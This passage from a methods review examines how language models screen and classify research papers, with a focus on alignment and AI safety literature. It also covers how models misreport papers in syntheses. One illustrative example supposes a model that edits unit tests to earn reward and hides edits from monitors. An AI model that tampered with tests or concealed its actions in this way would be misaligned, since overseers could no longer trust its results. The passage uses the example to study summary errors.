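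A prompt can also tell the model to lean towards inclusion. Godhwani and Benrimoh did this for a review of the symptoms that precede psychosis, and also grouped the criteria under headings. One model, grok-4-fast, went from finding 31 of the 71 relevant papers to finding 60, but the number of irrelevant papers it kept rose from 159 to 1,896, or about 60 more for each additional relevant paper.

If the model rates each paper, the reviewer can adjust the cutoff without running the model again. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT-4 rated 448 software engineering papers, 148 of them relevant. Keeping papers rated 5 or higher missed 35 relevant papers and wrongly kept 27. Lowering the cutoff to 4 reduced the number missed to 20 but raised the number wrongly kept to 68.

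Screening can also combine votes from several models. Zabaleta and Lin kept papers selected by at least three of their five strongest combinations of model and prompt. This gave an F2 of 0.808, compared with 0.786 for the best single combination. Adding a second, more lenient pool of voters raised recall to 100% on their test papers, with a precision of 27.5%. Accepting 98% recall raised precision to 41.1%.

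Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes, as pairs of human reviewers often do. Huotala and colleagues found that models mostly make the same decisions. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, on a measure less sensitive to prevalence than kappa. Two models from different companies may therefore be much less useful than two human reviewers.

In an actor–critic arrangement, a second model reviews the first model's decision. Godhwani and Benrimoh used grok-4-fast as the actor and gpt-5-nano as the critic. On a review of how studies use phone and sensor data in mental health, the pair found all 63 relevant papers when either model's selection was enough to keep a paper, and 60 when both had to agree. On the psychosis review, the either-model rule found 31 of 71 relevant papers, the same number as the actor alone, but wrongly kept papers rose from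 159 to 396. Requiring agreement reduced the wrongly kept papers to 80 but found only 22 relevant ones.

In a second pairing, with gpt-5-mini as the actor, the either-model rule found 39 relevant papers in the psychosis review, although gpt-5-mini had found 57 on its own. The rule can't keep fewer papers than its actor kept, so either gpt-5-mini's answers changed a lot between runs or one of the counts is wrong.

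Godhwani and Benrimoh also report that pairing made the confidence scores more reliable. They measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). On the psychosis review, it fell from 0.45 for the actor alone to between 0.03 and 0.05 for the pairs. But only 0.9% of those papers were relevant, so a program that rejected every paper with complete confidence would score 0.009. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a reviewer could use the confidence scores to find the missed papers.

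### Active learning and work saved over sampling

Active learning is an older approach in which a person makes the decisions and the software only reorders the queue. The reviewer labels a few papers, and a simple classifier learns from the labels and moves papers likely to be relevant to the front, retraining as the reviewer labels more. This lets the reviewer stop before the end of the queue, and the main risk is stopping too early.

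A reviewer has to write rules before a language model can start screening. Active learning instead requires the reviewer to make consistent decisions, and it can pick up a distinction that nobody has put into words. Simple classifiers do worse than language models when they make the decisions themselves. On five sets of software engineering papers that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-3.5 missed 11% to 26% of the relevant papers, while the best conventional classifier for each set missed 25% to 67%.

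The usual measure of the labour saved is work saved over sampling (WSS):

WSS = (TN + FN) / *N* − (1 − recall),

where *N* is the number of candidates. The first term is the share of papers that nobody has to read. The second subtracts what a reviewer could save by skipping papers at random, since someone who reads a random 95% of the candidates will find about 95% of the relevant ones and save 5% of the work. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*, the formula becomes

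WSS = (1 − *p*)(*r* + *s* − 1).

A tool with 95% recall and 90% specificity has a work saved over sampling (WSS) of 83% at 2% prevalence. The prompts with the best F1 scores in Adam and colleagues' test had 72.2% recall and 66.1% specificity. At 5% prevalence, they would remove about 64% of the papers, but their WSS would be only 36%.

When recall isn't fixed, a high WSS doesn't mean that few relevant papers were missed. On Godhwani and Benrimoh's phone-data review, gpt-5-mini had a WSS of 73% and missed no relevant papers. On their psychosis review, its WSS was nearly the same, at 71%, but it missed 14 of the 71 relevant papers. Researchers therefore often report WSS at the point where the reviewer has found 95% of the relevant papers. They can calculate this only for finished reviews, where all the relevant papers are known.

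SYNERGY is an open collection of about 169,000 records from 26 finished reviews, built for testing screening tools by simulation. A program replays each review and reveals a paper's label (relevant or not) only when the simulated reviewer reaches it. Ferdinands and colleagues (2023) ran similar simulations on six finished reviews in *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews*. They measured work saved over sampling (WSS), the share of records a reviewer avoids screening compared with reading in random order. At 95% recall, it ranged from 64% to 92%.

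### Results from different reviews

The clearest success is on a simple task, identifying reports of randomised trials. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on all 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes". The model kept all 210 trials and 870 other papers. Cochrane, an organisation known for its medical reviews, recommends a keyword filter for this task. That filter kept 1,988 other papers and missed one trial, whose abstract used "RCT" instead of "randomised".

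Yamoah and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to screen papers for a single review on generative AI in undergraduate computing courses. Before training, the model kept 94% of the irrelevant papers. After about two minutes of training on 315 labelled abstracts, it found 31 of the 34 relevant papers among 8,277 others, and 2.7% of the papers it kept were relevant.

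The table compares these results with those from the medical and software engineering tests. For the sepsis questions and the two mental health reviews, "relevant" means included after full-text screening.

| Papers | Candidates | Relevant | Model | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes trials | 6,377 | 210 | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 86% |
| Five sepsis questions | 16,669 | 41 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 85% |
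| Five sepsis questions | 16,669 | 41 | GPT-4o | 90% | 97% |
| AI in computing courses | 8,277 | 34 | Trained 1.2-billion-parameter model | 91% | 86% |
| Phone data in mental health | 821 | 63 | Gpt-5-mini | 100% | 79% |
| Symptoms before psychosis | 7,741 | 71 | Gpt-5-mini | 80% | 92% |
| 24 software engineering reviews | 34,528 | 4,197 | GPT-4o | 66% | 86% |
| 24 software engineering reviews | 34,528 | 4,197 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 93% |

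Four of these results have a specificity of 85% or 86%, but their recall ranges from 66% to 100%, so a stricter or more lenient cutoff can't explain the difference. The models were worse at separating relevant from irrelevant papers in the software engineering reviews.

One of the strongest results comes from otto-SR, the automated system that Cao compared with traditional pairs of reviewers. According to the preprint, otto-SR reached 96.7% recall and 97.9% specificity, against 81.7% recall for the pairs. The team that built the system produced these figures, and nobody else seems to have published a replication. The preprint names GPT-4.1 as the screening model. On the 24 software engineering reviews, GPT-4.1 found only 63% of the relevant papers. This is a reason not to assume that otto-SR's recall will carry over to other fields, although it isn't a direct test of otto-SR, which has its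 own prompts and also reads full texts.

### Whether newer models screen better

Huotala and colleagues posted their software engineering study in October 2026. They ran nine models on all 34,528 papers and 15 models on a sample of 1,726. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the tool's decisions with the reference standard:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

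The agreement score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over the reviews in the sample, the seven older models scored 0.347 and the eight newer ones 0.365. When every paper counted equally, the older models scored slightly higher, at 0.433 against 0.412.

MCC also depends on prevalence, so these values are hard to judge on their own. The tool with 95% recall and 90% specificity would score 0.37 at 2% prevalence and 0.77 at 20%. The share of relevant papers missed is a more direct measure of the problem. In the sample, the older models missed 49% and the newer ones 59%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average MCC but missed 62%, while the much older GPT-4o missed 36%.

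The newer models seem to have become stricter rather than worse, since their average precision was 64%, compared with 58% for the older ones. Greater strictness under the same prompt is a disadvantage for a reviewer who wants to miss few relevant papers, though a more inclusive prompt might reverse it. The study shows that upgrading the model doesn't reliably improve recall. It doesn't show how well models can perform at best, because it ran most of the newer ones at a low reasoning setting and stronger models have come out since.

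### Why the results differ so much

The share of relevant papers missed depended far more on the review than on the model. Averaged over the nine models, it ranged from 18% in the easiest software engineering review to 85% in the hardest.

Vague or badly worded rules explain part of this. The hardest review was about minimum viable products, the simplest versions of a product that a company can test on customers. One of its inclusion rules read "Do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs", and its examples suggest it was meant to reject hardware products. Models' agreement on this rule was barely above chance, with a score of 0.065. After Huotala and colleagues reworded it as an exclusion rule, agreement rose to 0.750.

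They rewrote the rules of seven difficult reviews in a similar way, splitting compound rules, spelling out abbreviations, removing negations, and deleting rules that nobody could check from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The share of relevant papers missed fell only from 88% to 83% on average, although for DeepSeek V4 Pro it fell from 89% to 69%. Clearer wording helps, but it can't supply distinctions that the original reviewers made but didn't write down.

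The choice of reference standard also changes the result. On the phone-data review, gpt-5-mini kept 73% of the papers that people had passed at the abstract stage, but 100% of those they finally included. On the psychosis review, the figures were 45% and 80%. Human reviewers pass many doubtful abstracts that they later reject, and rejecting these earlier removes nothing from the finished review. The software engineering labels record screening decisions, so some of the papers that appear to have been lost may be ones that reviewers would later reject.

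Some candidate lists are also harder to screen than others. Two of the 24 software engineering lists contain only relevant papers, and in several others more than half are relevant. The original reviewers had probably removed the obvious rejections before anyone recorded these lists. By contrast, a medical search returns many trials and many laboratory experiments, which are easy to tell apart.

A small, balanced test set can give a misleading picture of a model's precision. Yamoah and colleagues' trained model had 89% precision on 56 held-out abstracts, of which 30% were relevant, but only 2.7% on the remaining papers, of which 0.4% were relevant. The labelled set used for training and testing also contained 138 relevant papers, which left only 34 for the model to find. A reviewer starting a new search would have to do much of the work first to find enough relevant papers to train on.

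Choosing settings on the same papers used to measure recall can make recall look better than it is. Zabaleta and Lin chose the most precise voting rule that missed no relevant papers in their evaluation set, which came from 2,000 labelled records containing only 52 relevant papers. They then applied the rule to another 40,981 records. It kept 4,165, of which 1,767 were relevant. When they checked 500 of the 36,816 rejected records, they found two relevant papers. At that rate, the rule missed about 147 papers, and its recall was 92%, compared with 100% on the evaluation set. Because this estimate is based on only two missed papers, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

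A model may also have seen the finished review, including its list of accepted papers, during training. This can inflate a score, but it explains little of the spread in scores here. Oami and colleagues ran three of their four models in mid-2024, months before the sepsis guidelines came out, and two of those three found every relevant paper. The diabetes papers were published after GPT-4o-mini was released. The models had probably seen many of the software engineering reviews, which appeared between 2017 and 2023, yet their recall on those reviews was much lower.

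### Reporting standards and official guidance

Madeyski and colleagues wrote their LLM4SCREENLIT recommendations after examining 29 evaluations of screening models. Only seven had published all four cells of the results table. None of the five that claimed to save work had counted the cost of missed papers. The main recommendations are:

- Publish true and false positives and negatives for every model, review and prompt.
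- Report the share of relevant papers lost, and use MCC with and without extra weight on relevant papers to compare models.
- When using a tool for a real review, set the largest acceptable loss in advance and return the work to people if the tool exceeds it.
- Report unusable answers and how consistent the model's decisions are.
- Release the prompts, code and data, and say whether the model could have seen the review in training.
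- Give confidence intervals for tests on a sample and, where labels exist, consider comparing the model with a simpler classifier.

The weighted MCC multiplies the true positives and false negatives by a chosen number before applying the formula. With a weight of ten, a collection with 2% relevant papers is scored as if 17% were relevant. In 12 of 22 software engineering reviews, weighting changed which model scored best. The change typically happened at a weight of about 2.7, so a reviewer who considers a missed paper three times as bad as a wrongly kept one would often choose a different model.

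Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set standards for reviews in health, social policy and the environment. Their 2025 joint position on AI allows review authors to use it if they can show that this won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Authors remain responsible for the result, must have people oversee the tool, and must report any AI use that makes or suggests judgements.

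Showing that a tool is safe usually means testing it on a sample that people have labelled, but a small sample provides little evidence. If 2% of candidates are relevant, a random sample of 500 contains about ten relevant papers. A tool that keeps all ten could still miss a quarter of the relevant papers in the full set.

### Screening alignment papers

None of these benchmarks includes a review of alignment research. The nearest is probably one of the 24 software engineering reviews, Tambon and colleagues (2022), which asked how to certify machine-learning systems for safety-critical uses. Of its 1,024 candidate papers, 18% were relevant. The nine models averaged 46% recall and 74% precision. One rule excluded papers that aim only to improve a metric such as accuracy, and the models often disagreed about which papers it covered. A rule separating alignment research from work on making models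 more capable would require the same kind of judgement.

Abstracts of medical trials nearly always include the information needed to apply the sepsis rules, but alignment abstracts rarely state whether their authors consider the work alignment research. Narrower questions should be easier to answer. For reward hacking, a reviewer could ask whether the paper reports a model that scored well without doing the intended task, and separately whether it only proposes a new reward function. The language model could answer both questions from most abstracts, whatever term they use for reward hacking.

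SciLitBench gives some grounds for optimism. Its voting rule found an estimated 92% of the relevant papers, even though its subject is also a family of computational methods that authors describe in many different ways. But Zabaleta and Lin wrote both the rules and the labels, and documented difficult cases in a manual. Someone applying a one-sentence definition of alignment should expect recall closer to that of the software engineering reviews, perhaps around half with a strict prompt, whereas one careful human reader might find somewhat over 80% of the relevant papers.

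Forum posts are also harder to screen because many have no abstract. In Adam and colleagues' test, average recall was 86.6% when the models read abstracts and about 81% when they saw only titles. Medical titles usually name the disease and the treatment, whereas a forum title may be a joke or a question, so the drop in recall could be larger on LessWrong. Giving the model the opening paragraphs, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their map, is a reasonable substitute, but nobody seems to have measured how well it works for screening.

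Cost is no longer a good reason to filter papers by keyword first. Tran and colleagues paid about $0.0005 per abstract in March 2025, and at that price, screening everything submitted to arXiv in September 2026 would cost about $21. The time-consuming part is still dismissing the papers that the model wrongly keeps, about 5,600 a month at 86% specificity. A second, stricter model could shorten that list, but it would also reject some relevant papers. A reviewer should test the two models together on the same labelled sample and count the relevant papers that either one rejects.

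## Deciding which papers count as alignment research

Someone has to define alignment research before a model can identify it, and researchers define it very differently. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to reclassify 1,882 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had counted as AI safety, and only 27% fell into Silva's own safety class. Anyone using either count needs to know how much of that gap comes from different definitions and how much from mistakes.

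### Other meanings of "alignment"

Keyword matching is the simplest way to classify papers, but "alignment" is a poor keyword because it has other meanings. In machine translation, it can mean matching the words in a sentence to those in its translation. In work on models that handle both pictures and text, it can mean matching a picture to its description.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) indicates how many irrelevant papers such keywords bring in. It surveys research on making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways, using papers from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers. A paper became a candidate if it matched at least two of seven word stems: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech".

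The search required two keywords and found 1,089 candidates among 34,135 English abstracts. An algorithm grouped these by topic, and Dönmez and Falenska removed ten groups that were mainly about something else. Those groups included 69 papers on vision-language models, 33 on machine translation, 27 on recommender systems and 22 on education. Three master's students then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged 497 of them, or 63%, to be about alignment.

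The reported numbers for the removal step are inconsistent. Dönmez and Falenska write that it eliminated 373 of the 1,089 candidates, which would have left 716. But the sizes they list for the ten removed groups sum to 298, and all the groups together contain 1,088 papers, which leaves exactly 790. The 373 is probably a mistake, and one candidate is missing from the list of groups.

The 63% figure measures precision, and the survey gives no figure for recall. "Align" appeared in 3,344 abstracts, so at least 2,255 of those papers failed the two-keyword rule. One of the removed groups covered agents and sequential decision-making, and it could easily have included a paper on reward hacking.

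Some of the papers that passed also use the term "alignment" loosely. The final collection of 281 includes one on "popularity-aligned" models, which predict trendy responses on social media. In 69 of the 281 abstracts, the students found no clear statement of what behaviour the alignment was meant to produce.

The students disagreed at first about what counted as alignment. On a first batch of 50 papers, kappa between pairs of students averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. After they discussed their disagreements and received further guidance, the average rose to 0.80 on the next 50. Anyone writing a definition for a language model could do the same exercise first to find the cases people disagree about, which the prompt should cover.

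### Three definitions of AI safety

Most large classifiers identify papers on "AI safety", a term no clearer than "alignment". *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), a book chapter, associates AI ethics with the effects of present-day AI and AI safety with the transformative consequences of future AI, but treats both terms as fuzzy and overlapping.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes research statistics with CSET, uses a much broader definition. It counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and the testing of deployed systems, as well as alignment with human intentions. But it normally leaves out research agendas, and a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem is less likely to qualify. Much theoretical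 alignment research reframes problems, so even this definition can exclude work that alignment researchers consider central.

Roytburg and Miller define safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. They put bias, privacy and accountability under AI ethics.

Silva uses the narrowest definition of the three. It covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva puts work on the robustness of narrower models in a separate reliability class. Silva, who argues that the safety field ignores anti-Black racism, deliberately adopted the definition that dominates AI companies' safety frameworks.

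Applied to particular papers, the three sets of rules give different results:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by a language model | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Inputs that fool an image classifier | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| Gender bias in hiring software | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Training that protects private data | Usually not safety | Ethics | Ethics |

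### From definitions to labels

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them keyword patterns, that each vote on whether an article is relevant. The team combined the votes into approximate labels for the training data, including articles that nobody had read, and trained a logistic regression on those labels. This approach, known as weak supervision, reduces the amount of hand labelling needed. ETO's classifier started from a written definition, unlike the 2022 classifier by Kirchner and colleagues.

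On articles that people had labelled, ETO's classifier reached 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of these articles agreed with the first label only 75% of the time, which limits how much the scores mean. A second reader would have agreed with the classifier on some of its apparent errors.

The scores also don't carry over to ETO's full collection. ETO reports an F1 score of 76.3% for relevant articles and an average of 82.5% across relevant and irrelevant ones. Together with the precision and recall, these figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were relevant and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the rest. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the classifier labelled only about 2% of all AI research as safety, so it can't have wrongly accepted 13% of the irrelevant articles in the full collection. The test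 articles were evidently harder to judge than average, since many came from safety-related sources. Precision across the full collection could be higher or lower than 73%.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept any that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", but also "honesty" and "validation". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the remaining 11,831 papers by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main contribution it classified as safety or ethics.

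In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 90.7% of known safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41.3%. The known papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so recall is probably lower on other safety papers. The false positive rate must be lower for ordinary machine-learning papers, since only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. Most of the false matches in the test were probably ethics papers.

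The keyword step also produced odd differences between conferences. About 13% of NeurIPS papers passed it, compared with 6% at both ICLR and ICML. Gemini then rejected 47% of the NeurIPS candidates but 2% of those from ICLR. The final shares of papers included were much closer, between 5% and 7%. These conferences publish similar research, so the keyword filter probably didn't work the same way on all three.

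Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but this is evidently the plain agreement rate, because the checkers agreed with each other on 111 of the 120 papers, or 92.5%. If each checker accepted about half of the papers, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high. All 120 papers had passed the keyword filter, so the check doesn't cover papers lost at that step.

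Silva had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classify papers by title and abstract rather than by keyword, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term. The model sorted 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with instructions to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases. This produced 3,172 safety candidates and 5,202 ethics candidates.

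A second DeepSeek model then used a longer prompt, which included difficult examples, to rate whether safety or ethics was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal of each candidate paper. Silva dropped the papers where the topic was a side note, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Using the long prompt only on candidates cost about 81% less than using it on every paper.

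### Where two classifiers disagree

Silva matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers by title, conference and year, and compared the labels:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva: safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

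When both studies labelled a paper as either safety or ethics, they chose the same label 89% of the time. They disagree mostly about whether a paper belongs to either field or is ordinary machine learning. Silva's screen kept 96.6% of Roytburg and Miller's FAccT papers as ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of their NeurIPS papers. FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability, while NeurIPS covers machine learning in general.

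Silva moved 583 safety papers to reliability mostly because the definitions of safety differ. Roytburg and Miller's prompt includes robustness and interpretability in safety, whereas Silva created the reliability class to keep general robustness and explanation work out of the safety class. A reader who prefers the broader definition can merge Silva's safety and reliability classes, which raises the overlap from 27% to 58%.

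Differing definitions also explain why some of the 181 papers moved to ethics. Roytburg and Miller's prompt lists making a language model less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety, while Silva counts social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem.

The 604 papers that Silva moved to general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva's explanation is that they use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in work on "conservative" reinforcement learning, which discourages a model from trying actions that its training data doesn't cover. If so, Gemini misclassified many of them. But Roytburg and Miller trace the safety field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that includes safe exploration and coping with unfamiliar data. By that standard, some work on conservative reinforcement learning belongs in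 the safety field.

Nobody seems to have published human labels for these 604 papers, so the number of classification errors is unknown. Reviewers could estimate it by labelling a random sample twice, once under each definition. If the classifier's label conflicts with its own definition, the label is an error. If the label fits that definition, it reflects a difference between the definitions.

The 27% figure may still overstate the agreement, because it comes from Silva's first, more inclusive stage. The comparison also covers only papers that Roytburg and Miller had accepted, so it doesn't show how many safety papers their keywords missed. Only about 680 of Silva's 3,172 safety candidates appear in the comparison, partly because Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

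### What agreement between models shows

Silva checked the labels by having another model, Gemma 4 26B, repeat both stages on samples of papers with the same prompts. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper (kappa 0.89), but 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note (kappa 0.46).

The kappa is low partly because most candidates (77%) passed this second test. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.79. But the models also differed in strictness. The reported figures imply that Gemma would have confirmed about 91% of the candidates. Across all 8,374, that would mean about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

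One author then labelled the 131 cases on which the two models disagreed, and agreed with DeepSeek on 96. On whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, the author agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter count. The paper leaves unclear whether the author could see the models' labels while labelling.

The author sided with DeepSeek on whether to keep or drop a paper in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had wrongly kept the paper. The sample contained 200 papers that DeepSeek had kept, so at least 9% of those were mistakes, though the second stage may have removed some of them.

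The classifier's overall accuracy is unknown, because nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed. Two models that follow the same prompt can easily make the same mistake. Shared mistakes matter most among the 60,916 papers that the first stage rejected. If it wrongly rejected 1% of them, Silva's counts would be missing about 600 safety or ethics papers. A person could estimate this rate by labelling a random sample of rejected papers without seeing either model's answer.

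### How the definition changes the picture of the field

ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about twenty times as many as Silva's 2,182 from 2020 to 2025. Much of the difference arises because ETO covers English-language research from journals, preprint servers and conferences of all kinds. Although ETO defines safety more broadly, safety makes up a smaller share of its AI articles (about 2%) than of Silva's conference papers (3.1%). Readers therefore need to know which set of papers a percentage was calculated from to interpret it.

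Even one organisation's counts can shift for reasons unrelated to how much research is published. ETO credited American organisations with 30% of its 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. A newer table on ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. The field was growing, so the drop is more likely due to a change in ETO's data or methods than to a fall in American research.

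The growth figures differ even more, mostly because they cover different years. Silva's count rose 38-fold, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, whereas ETO reports a roughly fourfold rise (312% growth) from 2018 to 2023. Silva's count rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2023, to 160, and then eightfold in the next two years.

Silva's definition probably also adds to the growth. A paper on adversarial attacks counts as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model, but as safety if the target is a language model. As researchers turned from image classifiers to language models, similar work would have moved from reliability to safety. Adding the two classes for each year would show how much of the growth this explains.

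Silva also reports that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. That lead of 69 papers is too small to rely on, because another model would have confirmed over a thousand more candidates across the two classes. Safety has a more convincing lead, 1,255 to 836, when the three ethics conferences are left out.

Claims that an area is neglected depend on the narrowest labels, which are the least tested. Silva found only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk combined, and concluded that research on catastrophic risk is nearly absent from these conferences. Two of those papers are on control, while the conference tracker lists nine control papers, though it covers somewhat different venues and years.

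DeepSeek and Gemma agreed well on a paper's broad group of subfields, with a kappa of 0.83. But the same group includes all four of these subfields and 124 papers on safeguards, so a control paper labelled as safeguards would still count as agreement. Like the conference tracker, these labels therefore can't show how neglected control is at conferences.

A subfield's share of papers can also make it appear to vanish when it hasn't shrunk. Silva reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". But the number of agent foundations papers rose from 6 to about 8, while the rest of the field grew much faster. Silva's collection also doesn't include forum posts.

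How much safety research appears to address bias can depend heavily on how safety is defined. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable topics in safety. Silva found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities, but acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition used, which classifies most work on social bias as ethics.

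For that reason, Silva also used measures that don't depend on whether a paper is labelled safety or ethics. Among 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only 3 described the racial harm in safety vocabulary. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Both figures leave out any papers on race that the first stage put in reliability or general machine learning. Someone who suspects that few people study reward hacking could likewise search for it in all four classes, including reliability and general machine learning.

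## Summaries, syntheses and the references they cite

A language model can find the right papers on reward hacking, sort them correctly and still misreport what they show.

### Four errors in a synthesis

Suppose a paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model edited the unit tests in 12% of coding tasks, but never when the test files were read-only. A one-line summary might read, "The model edited unit tests to earn reward." That is true, but it leaves out the rate, the model's size and the read-only result. An AI assistant that combines several such summaries without going back to the papers can't recover those details, and may write, "Language models trained on coding tasks tamper with their tests."

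A synthesis on this subject could go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented reference | It cites "Test Tampering in Code Agents", which nobody has written |
| Unsupported citation | It cites the real paper for the claim that models hide their edits from monitors, which the paper never tested |
| Overgeneralisation | It turns a result on one small model into a claim about all language models |
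| Omission of contrary work | It leaves out a second paper, in which larger models left the tests alone |

An invented reference can also pair a real link with a made-up title, as the three in the Shallow Review do. An overgeneralised claim is technically unsupported too, but the cited paper supports part of it, so a quick look at the abstract will often seem to confirm it.

### What retrieval fixes

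Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. If a synthesis makes 20 statements that need support and its citations support 14 of them, citation recall is 70%. If 24 of its 30 citations help support their statements, citation precision is 80%, and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is about 75%. A synthesis that describes one paper accurately and ignores fifty others can score 100% on both measures.

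Asai, He and colleagues (2024) used these measures to test OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages, and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The model drafts an answer with citations, lists the draft's problems, searches again if something is missing, and then checks its citations. The accompanying benchmark, ScholarQABench, has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine.

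Retrieval almost eliminates invented references. When GPT-4o answered from memory, 79% of the computer-science papers and 95% of the biomedical papers it cited did not exist. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 92% and 98%. Asai and colleagues trained this smaller model for the task and connected it to a literature search system. It then invented no references, because each citation had to point to a passage the search had supplied.

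Retrieval helps less with citations that don't support their claims. On 100 computer-science questions, GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 0.1 without retrieval, 31 with ordinary retrieval and 40 with the full OpenScholar procedure. The trained small model reached 48, the same as PaperQA2, a rival literature agent. These scores are somewhat too low, because the test scores each sentence separately and the supporting citation is often in the next sentence. But a model given the right passage may still describe it incorrectly or attach it to the wrong claim.

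Scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used the small model. These preferences are weak evidence about citations, because only 9% of the 59 explanations that the team analysed mentioned citations, while 29% mentioned how much an answer covered. The team says that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis, according to Nature Asia's (2026) press release on the version of the paper that *Nature* published in February 2026.

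### Guessing rates and what they leave out

Current models still guess when they have no source. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The first rate below comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

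| Model | Effort setting | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions.

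Tests without sources also don't predict how often a system that reads papers will misreport them. They measure whether a model indicates that it can't recall a fact. A model with the paper open doesn't need to recall anything, and its typical mistake is to overstate the passage's claims. The small Llama model invented nearly all its references from memory and none with retrieval, so its error rate from memory would have been useless for predicting its error rate with retrieval.

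Whether a chatbot guesses matters when retrieval fails. Wu and colleagues asked chatbots for the bibliographic details of up to ten arXiv papers at once, and the search function often fetched far more pages than the task needed. GPT-5 mostly refused or returned an incomplete list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash filled the gaps with made-up details. Someone who asks for ten papers on reward hacking may therefore be worse off with ten complete entries than with six, because some of the ten may be made up.

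### Overgeneralised summaries

Models often drop the limits of a result even when summarising a single text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

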